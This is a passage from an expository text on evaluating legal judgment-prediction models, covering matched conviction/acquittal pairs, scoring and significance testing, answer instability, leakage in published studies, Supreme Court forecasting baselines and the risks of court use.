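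Steging and colleagues also tested a real rule, the duty to repair damage under Dutch tort law, which they coded as ten yes-or-no variables. Networks trained on 500 cases were 98% to 99% accurate on ordinary test cases. On cases that depended only on whether the act could be imputed to the person, accuracy was 91% to 94%, but always answering "yes" would have scored 87.5%. The networks had largely failed to learn this condition. Steging and colleagues report that the network they examined in detail wrongly imputed the act in 87.5% of the cases where it should not have, though the accuracies imply a lower figure, between a half and three quarters.

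Steging and colleagues turn this into a general method. Evaluators first check that the model's overall accuracy is high enough to make it worth investigating. Experts then write a separate test set for each legal condition, in which only that condition decides the answer, and the evaluators examine the model's output on each set. These experiments used coded variables and rules that the researchers already knew. For a real offence, lawyers have to list the conditions, and evaluators will not test any that the lawyers leave out.

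Bench-Capon thought that most unsuccessful real claims would fail on only one or two conditions, because people with no chance would not apply. Prosecutors similarly drop many hopeless cases, so defendants acquitted at trial probably often escaped conviction on a single point, and the networks did badly on such cases.

### Building the pairs

For text, the method comes from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020). Experts made small edits to test examples so that the correct answer changed. On ten datasets, none of them legal, performance was up to 25% lower on the edited examples than on the originals. A legal-outcome classifier could be tested in a similar way.

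1. Match the cases on charge, court and period. Two edited versions of one case match automatically. To pair real cases, researchers look for an acquittal and a conviction on the same charge, from the same court and within a year or two of each other. Neither the court's habits nor a change in the law can then explain the different verdicts.
2. Change one decisive fact. In one version of an assault case, Lee swings at Park, and Park punches him once and breaks his jaw. In the other, Park punches Lee once and breaks his jaw, and Lee swings back. The two texts contain nearly the same words, but Park can claim self-defence only in the version where Lee attacked first.
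3. Have at least two lawyers decide each version separately, without seeing the intended answer. Striking second does not justify a punch if the attack was already over. If the lawyers disagree, the pair does not have a clear correct answer and belongs in a separate group.
4. Edit in both directions, turning some convictions into acquittals and some acquittals into convictions, and lightly reword the unedited versions too. Otherwise a model may learn to recognise the editing, as probably happened with the invented acquittals used for training.
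5. Add pairs in which only an irrelevant detail changes, such as the name of the bar or the day of the week. These edits should be about as long as the decisive ones. The correct verdict stays the same.

Gardner and colleagues advise against choosing edits based on where a particular model fails, because the test would then be fitted to that model's weaknesses. For many of their datasets, they needed about a person-week to produce roughly 1,000 good examples. Legal edits will take longer if lawyers have to check every one.

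The largest legal collection of this kind is CAIL-MC, which Wang and colleagues built from the Chinese convictions in CAIL2018. It has 11,478 pairs covering 261 charges, and each pair changes one condition concerning the offence, its unlawfulness or the defendant's culpability. Wang and colleagues removed phrases that reveal the outcome, planned which condition to change, generated the new version and automatically checked its facts and law. Annotators trained in criminal law then inspected a selection of the pairs. In a collection this large, some pairs probably still have wrong answers, so a smaller set that lawyers have read in full is a useful check on results from CAIL-MC.

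### Scoring the pairs

Each pair has one version that calls for conviction and one that calls for acquittal. A model can respond to a pair in four ways. The table shows invented results for two models on 100 pairs.

| Result | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | 60 |
| One right: conviction predicted twice | 40 | 20 |
| One right: acquittal predicted twice | 20 | 0 |
| Reversed: both wrong | 0 | 20 |

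Both models have a false guilty rate of 40% and a false acquittal rate of 20%. In general, the false guilty rate is the share of pairs with two predicted convictions plus the share reversed, and the false acquittal rate is the share with two predicted acquittals plus the share reversed. It follows that

separation = share both right − share reversed

which is 0.40 for both models. But Model C never changes its answer in the wrong direction. Its errors are failures to respond to the edit, and most of them are predicted convictions, the pattern of guilty bias. Model D changes its answer in 80 pairs and gets a quarter of those changes backwards. It may be reacting to the words around the punch without connecting them to the right person. Coin tosses would give 25 pairs in each row, so a share of pairs both right means little until the reader also has the share reversed.

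Pairs with an irrelevant change provide another baseline. If a model changes its verdict in 45% of the decisive pairs and 40% of the irrelevant ones, it is mostly responding to any change in the text. Liu and colleagues ran a test of this kind by reordering the evidence in their civil cases, and the predictions shifted.

If the model gives probabilities or margins, evaluators can also count how often it gives a higher acquittal score to the version that should end in acquittal than to the other version. A model that predicts conviction for both versions but ranks 95 of 100 pairs correctly has used the decisive fact, and changing the cut-off may be enough to correct its predictions. Changing the cut-off won't help a model that ranks only about 50 pairs correctly.

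An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows why a test has to score both halves of a pair. They took pairs that a language model, Qwen3-8B, had judged correctly and measured the average difference between the model's internal vectors for the innocent and guilty versions. They then added this difference to the vectors for innocent versions that the model had wrongly labelled guilty. When they scaled the difference up enough, it reversed the verdict in 71% to 83% of those cases, depending on the legal stage. But the same change lowered the margins of the matching guilty versions.

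Pairs are better for finding a model's failures than for showing that it is competent. Gardner and colleagues point out that nobody can write every possible edit of a case, so a model that passes may still fail on untried edits. For instance, a perfect score on pairs that differ in who struck first does not show that the model handles intent. Small tests also give imprecise scores. If a model gets 60 of 100 pairs right, the 95% interval runs from 50% to 69%, and it is wider if several pairs come from the same original case.

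### When the two texts do not differ

Researchers who match real acquittals with real convictions will find some pairs whose texts contain no relevant difference. The court may have believed a witness in one case and not in the other, while both summaries say only that she testified. A classifier should give the same output for both cases and will therefore be wrong about one, so such pairs put a ceiling on accuracy. A model that gets both right has done so either by chance or by using a hint of the outcome.

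As with the unclear cases behind that ceiling, an intermediate probability is the best answer. If courts convict in three quarters of all cases with this description, the classifier should output a 75% chance of conviction, even though exactly half of the defendants in the matched pairs were convicted. Evaluators need an unmatched sample from the same court to check the 75%, because matching changes the base rate.

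Researchers can find these pairs by showing lawyers both texts, telling them that one defendant was acquitted, and asking which. One lawyer guessing will be right half the time, but three guessing independently will all be right on only one pair in eight. If the lawyers do no better than chance over a group of pairs, identical predictions on that group are not evidence of guilty bias. The lawyers may still have missed something, so researchers should report the group separately rather than delete it.

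### Appeals that reverse a verdict

Sometimes two courts reach opposite verdicts in the same case on the same record, which gives researchers a test pair they don't have to write themselves. *Judge AI* describes the case of Momčilo Perišić, the highest-ranking officer of the Yugoslav army, who supported the Bosnian Serb forces during the war in the 1990s. In 2011 an international tribunal convicted him of aiding and abetting their crimes. In 2013 its Appeals Chamber overturned the conviction because the prosecution had not proved that his support was "specifically directed" at the crimes. The following year, in another case, the Appeals Chamber held that the law does not require specific direction.

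Perišić's conduct did not change between 2011 and 2013, so a classifier that receives only the facts should give the same output for both verdicts. To test whether it can distinguish the verdicts, researchers have to include the rule each court applied, so that the rule changes within the pair. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) uses this design with human rights cases. It asks a language model whether the facts violate the right to private and family life, then whether the same facts violate the ban on torture. The correct answer can be the same under both articles, so the paper treats the cases where the correct answers differ as the cleaner test.

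Most reversals are unsuitable as pairs of a conviction and an acquittal. Song, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Multi-task Learning with Task Dependency for Appeal Judgment Prediction*, collected 33,238 Chinese criminal appeals and gave the same label to every case in which the appeal court changed anything. In one of their examples, a man was sentenced to six months for stealing from a shop. The appeal court reduced his punishment because he had surrendered to the police, but he was still guilty of theft. His surrender was also a new fact on appeal, so the two courts did not decide on the same record.

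*AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to find suitable pairs. It links 7,351 Chinese trial judgments to their appeals and labels each reversal as an error of fact, an error of law or a procedural violation, with any new facts listed separately. Researchers could pick out the criminal cases in which the appeal court acquitted for an error of law on unchanged facts. There may not be many, since only 10.7% of the judgments (about 790) were reversed, including those sent back for retrial.

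These cases are also far from a random sample. Yang and colleagues started with 4.7 million documents and lost most of them because nobody appealed, the parties settled or withdrew, or the records didn't match. People usually appeal when they have something to argue, and appeal courts in many countries are reluctant to reconsider whether a witness was truthful. Reversals therefore involve many disputes over legal rules and relatively few over whether witnesses were truthful. In the United States, where courts may not overturn a jury's acquittal, nearly all reversals go from conviction to acquittal. A classifier's error rate on such pairs therefore does not estimate its false guilty rate in an ordinary criminal court.

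Researchers should take the facts for both halves of the pair from the trial judgment, because the appeal court's wording may leak its decision.

### The same case file for judges and language models

Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied in an invented car accident case. A passenger had suffered severe injuries, and an earlier judge had put her pain and suffering and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law limited such damages to $250,000, while Nebraska law had no limit.

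Some judges received the case as if they sat in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others received it as if they sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to be the state where both people lived. They also swapped the two states and varied which party deserved more sympathy, which gave eight versions. The intended answers were:

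| | Accident in Kansas, both live in Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, both live in Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Case heard in Wyoming | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| Case heard in South Dakota | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

The facts change along each row, and the rule changes down each column. Either change also changes the correct answer. Changing which party is more sympathetic should make no difference.

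In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same materials to GPT-5, running each of the eight versions 25 times. GPT-5 gave the intended answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it in 52% of their decisions. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges. Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time.

The older GPT-4.1 scored 50%, the score expected from guessing. It always chose the law of the state where the two people lived, so it followed the South Dakota standard every time and the Wyoming rule never. When the facts changed, it got both versions right in South Dakota and both wrong in Wyoming. A model that always chose Nebraska law to avoid the limit on damages would also score 50%, but it would get exactly one version right in every such pair. Results on the pairs therefore distinguish these two habits from each other and from guessing, which the overall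 score does not.

The judges' 52% should be interpreted more cautiously. Each judge decided only one version, so nobody knows how any individual judge would have responded to a change in the facts or the rule. Posner and Saran also doubt that the South Dakota standard has a single correct answer, because it lets a court weigh several connections to each state. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all in Kansas. Averaged over the versions, the judges gave the intended answer about 77% of the time in Wyoming and 45% in South Dakota. Part of the gap between judges and GPT-5 may therefore come from counting reasonable uses of discretion as errors. Lawyers should catch this problem when they check a pair.

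The judges also seem to have disliked the limit on damages. Only 31% of them applied it, although applying it was the intended answer in 46% of their cases. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges may have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) did find that legally irrelevant details about a defendant affected judges. They gave each of 31 federal judges a version of the Perišić case with one of two precedents and one of two defendants. One defendant had expressed regret and worked for reconciliation after the war, and the other had mocked the tribunal. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. None of the judges' written reasons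 mentioned the defendant's character. Reading a decision-maker's explanation is therefore no substitute for changing a detail and observing the verdict, and there is little reason to trust a language model's explanations more.

*Judge AI* tested GPT-4o on this same case. The defendant's character did not affect the model's decisions when Posner and Saran asked it to decide as a judge, but did affect its answers when they asked it to evaluate the trial judgment as a legal scholar. A model that passes an irrelevant-detail test with one prompt may therefore fail it with another.

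Some newer models were also sensitive to the defendant's character. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may not have responded to it because they had to shorten some of the documents. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their description of the method, in which the details about character appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, and GPT-4o received both in full.

### What settled facts leave out

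In both experiments, the facts were settled before the judges or the models began. An earlier judge had written findings about the car accident, and the war crimes file contained a statement of agreed facts. GPT-5's perfect score shows that it could apply a choice-of-law rule to findings someone else had made, but neither experiment tested whom it would believe when a victim and a defendant contradict each other.

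That decision determines the outcome of many criminal trials. Gennaioli and Shleifer argue in *Judicial Fact Discretion* that trial judges have considerable freedom in finding facts, which they may use to pursue their own policy preferences or, when the law is unsettled, to avoid being reversed on appeal. If so, a model that applies the law correctly to a judge's findings has done only the easier part of the task.

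Wang and colleagues test one aspect of this with a second set of cases. Each case has four versions:

- the full facts that support the charge
- a shorter text that still contains enough to support it
- a shorter text without the decisive support
- the accusation alone

The shorter text that still has enough evidence to convict controls for length, because a model could otherwise learn to predict acquittal whenever the description is short. These cases test whether a model detects missing evidence, but not how it weighs conflicting evidence.

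To test that, researchers could write pairs of cases in which only the quality of the evidence changes. In one version, a bystander with no connection to either man says that Park struck first. In the other, the witness is Lee's sister, and she told the police something different on the night. Lawyers will often disagree about the verdict in such cases, so it would be artificial to label one verdict correct. Suppose eight out of ten lawyers would convict on the bystander's evidence and three out of ten on the sister's. A good model's probability of conviction should drop from the first version to the second, and evaluators can compare that drop with the lawyers' drop of 50 percentage points.

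### Asking the same question twice

A model's answer can change even when the text does not. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, turned 500 US appeals, each with one dissenting judge, into short legal questions. Each question had three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, with the names changed. The researchers asked three models every question 20 times, using identical wording and setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero.

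| Model | Questions with conflicting answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme conclude that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did slightly better than chance and Gemini 1.5 did worse. They calculated a margin of error of just under one point by treating each model's 10,000 answers as independent. But there were only 500 different questions, and a model usually gave the same answer each time it was asked the same question. The real margin is closer to four points, so all three models' scores are consistent with chance.

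The researchers could only guess at the causes of the instability. One possibility is that computers add long series of numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which produces tiny rounding differences. A legal expert compared contradictory answers from the same model and found none of the legal analysis unsound. The answers differed in the weight given to each argument. Real judges had disagreed on these questions, so the rates of instability would probably be lower for ordinary cases.

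Instability can make a model seem to respond to a decisive fact. Suppose a model predicts conviction in a random 70% of its runs, regardless of who struck first. If an evaluator runs each version of a pair once, the two predictions will differ in 42% of pairs on average. Both predictions will be right in half of those pairs and wrong in the other half, so the separation averages zero. An evaluator who counts only the pairs with two right predictions will still give the model a score of 21%.

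Evaluators can avoid this by running each version many times and comparing the shares of predicted convictions. If a model predicts conviction in 14 of 20 runs when Park strikes first and in 13 of 20 when Lee does, chance could easily explain the difference. The share of runs is not a calibrated probability, especially if the variation comes from rounding. GPT-5 gave the same answer every time in the car accident experiment, even though Posner and Saran could not set its temperature to zero. But a model that gives stable answers when the rule is clear may still vary in a close case, so evaluators have to measure stability on the same kind of cases as the pairs.

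## Comparing classical and neural models fairly

Neural models cost more to run than word-count classifiers and are harder to inspect, so a law office has good reason to prefer the simpler model unless the neural one clearly predicts better. Many published comparisons can't show whether it does, because their models differ in more than design. One model may have received the whole judgment while the other received only the first page, or the researchers may have spent far longer tuning one than the other.

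### What has to be equal

Both models need the same training cases, test cases and text. Researchers can easily give them different amounts of text by mistake, because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens and the software that prepares its input can discard the rest without stopping the program. If a word-count model then scores higher, the reason may be only that BERT never received the evidence of self-defence on page four. Researchers can check by running both models twice, once on the first 512 tokens and once on the full document, which BERT can process in pieces. The difference between the models' scores on the short text reflects their designs, and each model's gain from the full text measures the effect of length.

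Cleaning the text can also favour one type of model. Word-count models often do better without punctuation, numbers and very common words. But standard lists of common words include "not", so "did not strike first" can turn into "strike first". Removing these words hurts a neural model more, since it learned from ordinary sentences. Each model should get the preparation that suits it, starting from the same source text.

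Researchers should try the same number of settings for each model and choose among them by the same metric on the same part of the training data. For a prompted language model, the wording of the prompt also counts as a setting. Training a neural network involves random steps, so its score changes from run to run. A fair comparison uses the average score over several runs instead of the best one.

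A prompted model that has seen no cases from the court is also at a disadvantage because, unlike a trained classifier, it hasn't learned how often the court acquits. Researchers can state the acquittal rate in the prompt or include some cases with their outcomes. Otherwise, they are comparing what the models have learned about the court as well as how they are designed.

### Testing a three-point gap

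Suppose a neural model is right about 237 of 300 test cases (79%) and a word-count model about 228 (76%). The two accuracies alone don't show whether the gap could be chance. That depends on how often the models disagree:

| | Word-count model right | Word-count model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Neural model right** | 210 | 27 |
| **Neural model wrong** | 18 | 45 |

McNemar's test ignores the 255 cases that both models got right or both got wrong. If the models were equally accurate, each of the other 45 cases would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

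χ² = (27 − 18)² / (27 + 18) = 81/45 = 1.8

The test statistic would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. The p-value is about 0.18, or 0.23 with an exact coin-toss calculation, so two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −1.4 to 7.4 points.

The same three-point gap can be statistically significant if the models disagree less. With 17 disagreements split 13 to 4, the exact p is 0.049. Researchers should therefore publish each model's prediction for every case. If models disagree as often as the two in the original comparison, a test set needs about 1,300 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a real three-point gap.

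When acquittals are rare, a test on all cases mostly compares performance on convictions, so acquittals need their own test. Suppose 15 of 300 defendants were acquitted, and the neural model finds every acquittal the classical model finds, plus five more. McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.0625, which is not significant at the 5% level. The test assumes independent cases, so if many defendants were tried together, a bootstrap that resamples whole trials is safer.

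### Baselines that don't use the facts

A gap between two models means little if neither does better than a simple rule. The simplest rule always predicts the most common outcome. A slightly better one estimates each defendant's chance of acquittal as the acquittal rate for that charge in the training cases alone. At a cut-off of one half, the second rule will usually predict conviction for everyone, so researchers should compare it with the models on AUROC or the Brier score. In the invented example of offences X and Y, the charge alone gave an AUROC of 0.79.

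For appeals, the lower court's result is a strong baseline. Only 10.7% of the Chinese judgments in *AppellateGen* were reversed, so always predicting "not reversed" would be right about 89% of the time. The US Supreme Court chooses its cases and reverses most of them, so always predicting reversal is the useful baseline there.

Researchers can fit a logistic regression on charge, court and year. If a neural model given the full text can't beat that regression, the text has added nothing measurable.

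### Four model types on human rights cases

Steging and colleagues also compared their four models on balanced sets of human rights judgments by ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the cases serves once as the test set. They found no clear winner, and in the main comparison on their larger dataset, BERT did not come first for any of the nine articles or for all of them combined. The table gives the MCC for all articles combined, depending on which section of the judgment the models received:

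| Input | Support vector machine | Naive Bayes | Random forest | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Facts | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Procedure and facts | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

The models were tested under slightly different conditions. BERT received at most 512 tokens, with common words removed as they were for the other models. Steging and colleagues searched for the best settings for three of the models but used settings from an earlier study for the support vector machine.

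Truncation probably affected the last row. Adding the facts to the procedure section raised the MCC of the three classical models by 0.05 to 0.07, but BERT's by only about 0.015. The procedure section comes first in a judgment. If the combined text kept that order, the procedure filled much of BERT's limited input and truncation removed many of the facts.

The procedure section is also an informative baseline. It describes how the application moved through the court and contains little about what happened to the applicant, yet the random forest achieved an MCC of 0.45 with it. The facts raised this only to 0.51.

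The token limit can't fully explain why a truncated BERT had an F1 of only 0.17 in an earlier study, though Steging and colleagues, who cite the study, attribute the score to it. A version that encoded every fact separately had an F1 of 0.82. Violations made up 66% of the test cases, so answering "violation" every time would give an F1 of 0.80 for violations, or a macro-F1 of 0.40. The truncated BERT did worse than this baseline, which uses no text at all, and that suggests something went wrong in training. Steging and colleagues' own BERT had the same limit and classified 71.2% of a balanced set correctly. A third study reached 0.82 with a support vector machine, so even the improved BERT had no clear advantage over a classical model.

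How Steging and colleagues organised the task often mattered more than which type of model they used. They compared one general model for all articles with a group of nine specialist models, one per article, that predicted a violation if any specialist did. The general model had a higher MCC than the specialist group when both used a support vector machine (0.37 against 0.28), a random forest (0.36 against 0.15) or BERT (0.28 against 0.14). Only naive Bayes did equally well both ways.

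### Brazilian verdicts with the answer in the text

Bertalan and Ruiz (2022), in *Using attention methods to predict judicial outcomes*, tested eleven classifiers on decisions from the São Paulo state court. They had 1,681 homicide cases, half of them acquittals, and 786 corruption cases, a quarter of them acquittals. These are some of the accuracies, again from ten-fold cross-validation:

| Model | Homicide | Corruption |
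|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest outcome | 50.2% | 74.9% |
| Support vector machine | 95.2% | 87.7% |
| Decision tree | 89.3% | 96.8% |
| Multilayer perceptron (simple neural network) | 98.5% | 74.9% |
| Recurrent neural network | 85.3% | 80.4% |
| Gated recurrent unit (GRU) | 99.2% | 99.7% |

The GRU, a neural network that processes words in order and has a mechanism for retaining earlier ones, outperformed the other models, but the task was to identify verdicts already in the text rather than predict them. Bertalan and Ruiz kept only decisions that explicitly stated a conviction or acquittal, then gave the models the text of those same decisions. They describe removing common words but do not mention removing the verdict. Another of their networks weighted each word by importance, and the highest-ranked words in homicide convictions included those for "sentence", "prison" and "regime"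 (the Brazilian legal term for the conditions in which a convicted person serves the sentence).

On corruption cases, the multilayer perceptron did no better than always predicting conviction. The recurrent network's precision and recall imply a false guilty rate of about 75%, even though its accuracy was 80.4%.

These network designs are now old, and the ranking has little bearing on current models. The study is still a useful warning because a reader who saw only the accuracies would conclude that neural networks understand Brazilian criminal law better than simpler models do.

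### Workers' compensation before and after the findings

In *Predicting Workers' Compensation Dispute Outcomes with Large Language Models*, Manathunga and Doan (2026) varied both the model and the text it received. They used decisions from North Carolina, where a state commission settles disputes between injured workers and their employers. Each model predicted whether the worker won, given either the issues for the hearing, which briefly state what the parties disagreed about, or the commission's full findings of fact.

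The trained models learned from 80% of the cases, while eight prompted language models, including GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3, received no examples. The table covers the test cases shared by all the models, 1,221 with issues and 2,845 with findings. Separation is calculated from the published rates, using wins and losses in place of convictions and acquittals.

| Model | Issues: accuracy | Issues: separation | Findings: accuracy | Findings: separation |
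|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a win for the worker | 63.2% | 0 | 64.5% | 0 |
| Random forest on word counts | 69.3% | 0.25 | 76.4% | 0.38 |
| BERT, average of 20 runs | 68.7% | 0.32 | 71.6% | 0.37 |
| Prompted models, average of eight | 50.7% | 0.10 | 84.1% | 0.72 |

Given only the issues, the random forest and BERT were almost equally accurate. BERT's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so a single run could have put either model ahead. BERT had higher separation because the random forest predicted a win too often.

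The prompted models scored below the rule that always predicts a win, partly because their prompts didn't include how often workers win. Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted a loss almost every time. It identified about 99% of the losses and 3% of the wins, for an accuracy of 38.4%. Adding the base rate to the prompt would probably have helped. But the prompted models were also the worst at separating wins from losses, so the missing base rate explains only part of their low scores.

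When the input included the findings, the order reversed, and GPT-4.1-mini did best with 88.0%. It led the random forest by more than 11 points on 2,845 cases, a difference that would be significant under McNemar's test however much the two models' errors overlapped.

Some of the conditions favoured the prompted models. Manathunga and Doan removed digits, punctuation and common words for the trained models, including BERT, and reduced the remaining words to their stems. The prompted models received ordinary sentences with names and dates masked. When Manathunga and Doan also tested the prompted models on the stripped text, the models did worse on most measures. BERT probably also received only the beginning of long findings, which could be why it gained least from them.

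Tuning was also a problem, because Manathunga and Doan chose the settings of the tree-based models by recall, the share of workers' wins that a model identifies. A model can get perfect recall by predicting a win every time, and one version of gradient boosting did that with both kinds of text. Manathunga and Doan then compared the average of the prompted models with the average of the trained ones, including the one that always predicted a win. Comparing the best models is fairer, and the prompted models still do better. With an adjusted cut-off, the best separation any trained model achieved on the findings was about 0.45.

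But the commission writes its findings in the same document as its decision. If the main dispute is whether a fall at work caused a back injury, a finding that the fall caused it nearly settles the case. Manathunga and Doan assume that the findings exist before the hearing, but concede that a reader may get a sense of the result from them. Moving from issues to findings raised accuracy by 33 points for the prompted models, 7 for the random forest and 3 for BERT. Large language models are evidently much better at working out what findings imply. An insurer deciding whether to contest a new claim doesn't have those findings, and the random forest was the better model for that use.

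The prompted models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may do better when given only the issues. But no model can recover evidence that a one-line statement of the dispute leaves out.

### What baselines do to Supreme Court forecasts

Researchers have forecast US Supreme Court rulings for decades, usually from material that existed before the ruling, so these studies have less trouble with leakage. They also show how much our view of a score depends on what we compare it with. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) recounts the main results. In 2004 Ruger and colleagues published the results of a contest in which a model with six coded variables, such as the issue and the type of petitioner, correctly predicted 75% of one term's cases, while individual legal experts were correct in about 59%.

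In 2017 Katz, Bommarito and Blackman reported about 70% of cases and 72% of votes for a random forest tested on nearly two centuries of rulings. Stiglitz retrained both models, with some changes, and tested them on the term that began in October 2024:

| Predictor | Votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always reverse | 65% | 73% |
| Ruger and colleagues' model | 68% | 72% |
| Katz and colleagues' model, using only what was known at argument | 68% | 73% |
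| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| Human crowd | 81% | 76% |

At the case level, both older models did no better than predicting reversal every time. The 2017 model reached 75% with all its original variables, which include when the Court decided the case. That is one more correct answer across the 56 cases than always predicting reversal.

Stiglitz fine-tuned an open language model with 70 billion parameters on the terms from 2010 to 2023. Its input came from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of the oral argument. The model gives a probability for each justice's vote, and a simulation combines these into a probability for the case.

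An accuracy of 82% means the model predicted 46 of 56 cases correctly. The 95% interval runs from 70% to 90%, which includes the 73% scored by a rule that always predicts reversal. We can compare the model with this rule case by case, because the counts can be calculated from the published precision and recall. The model correctly predicted 7 of the 15 cases in which the Court upheld the lower court, all of which the rule gets wrong. It got 2 of the 41 reversals wrong, while the rule gets them all right. An exact McNemar test on this 7 to 2 split gives a p-value of 0.18.

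The model's weakness resembles guilty bias. It missed more than half of the decisions that upheld the lower court, including five of the six unanimous ones. Stiglitz suggests that it predicts the usual outcome when the signals in a case are weak. It did worst on criminal procedure, where it got 6 of 10 cases right.

The crowd's 76% comes from FantasySCOTUS, an online league that Josh Blackman started in 2009. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026), Blackman writes that its best players predict up to 85% of cases. Stiglitz also gives results by vote margin for 54 cases, which work out to 44 correct for the model and 42 for the crowd. A two-case lead would not be statistically significant whichever cases they disagreed on. The crowd was ahead on individual votes, but its players could read commentary and wait until just before the ruling, while the model had to make its prediction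 at the end of the oral argument.

Stiglitz notes that other researchers got 76% to 82% on the previous term by prompting general-purpose models without fine-tuning. Because the terms differ, these numbers don't show whether the fine-tuning helped. Stiglitz's test of oral argument is better designed because it compares two versions of the same model, trained with and without the argument data. The version with the data predicted votes better. The gain was large for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor and close to zero for Alito, Thomas and Barrett.

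A weak baseline can make almost any model look successful. *Blind Judgement*, a 2023 paper, trained nine small language models, each on one justice's opinions, and reported "better-than-random accuracy" on 96 cases. About 60% accuracy would be enough to beat a coin toss on that many cases, but always predicting reversal scored 73% in Stiglitz's test term. Legalytics, a newsletter on court statistics, uses better baselines. It compares its measures of oral argument in 56 decisions with simple rules and with scores for the justices' ideology.

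Justices' ideology is an important baseline for predicting individual votes. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. They conclude that conventional metrics overstated the models' ability, because much of the accuracy on votes came from the justices' usual alignment rather than analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

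A model can predict most votes correctly and still get the outcome wrong. Suppose it predicts that the six conservative justices will vote to reverse and the three liberals will vote to uphold. If two conservatives join the liberals, the lower court's decision stands by five votes to four, but the model has still predicted seven of nine votes correctly, or 78%. A fair baseline for votes therefore predicts that each justice will take their usual side. In criminal cases, the equivalent baseline is the acquittal rate for the charge and the court.

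### When added complexity helps

A more complex model can outperform a simpler one just by exploiting leakage better. The clearest evidence comes from the human rights cases that Medvedeva and colleagues tested before and after judgment. On the final judgments, H-BERT beat the support vector machine by 5 to 13 points of macro-F1 in each year from 2016 to 2019. On the communicated cases, which were still undecided, its lead was never more than 2 points. Testing only on judgments would have overstated the neural model's advantage in predicting undecided cases.

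Part of that advantage could be legitimate, since a model that processes text better also gets more out of the extra evidence in a judgment. The workers' compensation results have the same ambiguity, but the Brazilian results don't, because the text included the verdict.

More complex models don't always exploit leaks better. On the Employment Tribunal claims, counts of three-word phrases did as well as vectors from a neural encoder and better than a prompted DeepSeek model. The amount of training data also matters. When models were trained on about 670 French custody rulings, the best word-count model outscored all three BERT-type encoders on the facts and reasons.

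Neural models have the largest potential advantage over classical ones when the outcome depends on how the facts relate to each other. Counting single words can't show whether Lee or Park struck first, and counting short phrases helps only if the training cases include the relevant phrases. The choice-of-law problem also depended on a combination of facts, and GPT-5 solved it every time. But GPT-4.1 did no better than guessing, so a complex design alone is not enough.

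None of these studies compared classical and neural models on matched pairs of convictions and acquittals. The most informative comparison would do this with text written before the verdict. If the neural model gets more pairs right without reversing more of them, it is making better use of the decisive facts. If it does better only on finished judgments, the simpler model is the better choice for undecided cases.

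## What a court would need to see

Most of the papers that Medvedeva and McBride reviewed say only that a classifier could help "legal professionals". That term covers clerks, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges, who work from different documents and have different duties. A wrong prediction also harms different people depending on which of these professionals acts on it.

| Use | If the tool wrongly predicts conviction | If the tool wrongly predicts acquittal |
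|---|---|---|
| Sorting files for hearings | A defendant with a good defence gets too short a hearing | The court reserves time it doesn't need |
| Flagging possible wrongful convictions | An innocent prisoner gets no review | Reviewers read a file for nothing |
| Advising a defendant on a plea offer | The defendant pleads guilty to a charge that would have failed | The defendant refuses a good offer and gets a heavier sentence |
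| Informing a judge | The judge may convict someone they would have acquitted | The judge may acquit someone they would have convicted, at the expense of victims and the public |
| Deciding the case | The defendant is punished unless an appeal succeeds | A guilty person goes free, in some countries with no appeal |

Sorting files is low-risk if the categories have nothing to do with the verdict. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of sorting requests for legal help by area of law, where lawyers can label a sample and compare their labels with the program's. Sorting files by expected outcome is forecasting, even if a clerk uses the result only to schedule hearings. The court would have to find out how often cases given a short hearing slot ran over or ended in acquittal.

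A tool for finding wrongful convictions can be useful even if most of its flags are wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 convictions are unsound, and the tool flags half of these and 5% of the sound ones. Reviewers would then read 545 files to find 50 unsound convictions, compared with about 5,000 if they chose files at random. The 50 people the tool misses are at risk, because a review body may treat an unflagged file as cleared. Reviewers therefore also have to read a random sample of unflagged files.

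Researchers can't get these numbers from ordinary test sets, which count a prediction as correct if it matches the verdict, because here the verdict itself is in doubt. They need to test the classifier on convictions that courts later overturned, like those of the five Zhous, and give it only documents from before the reversal. Even then, the test covers only the kinds of mistake that somebody eventually noticed.

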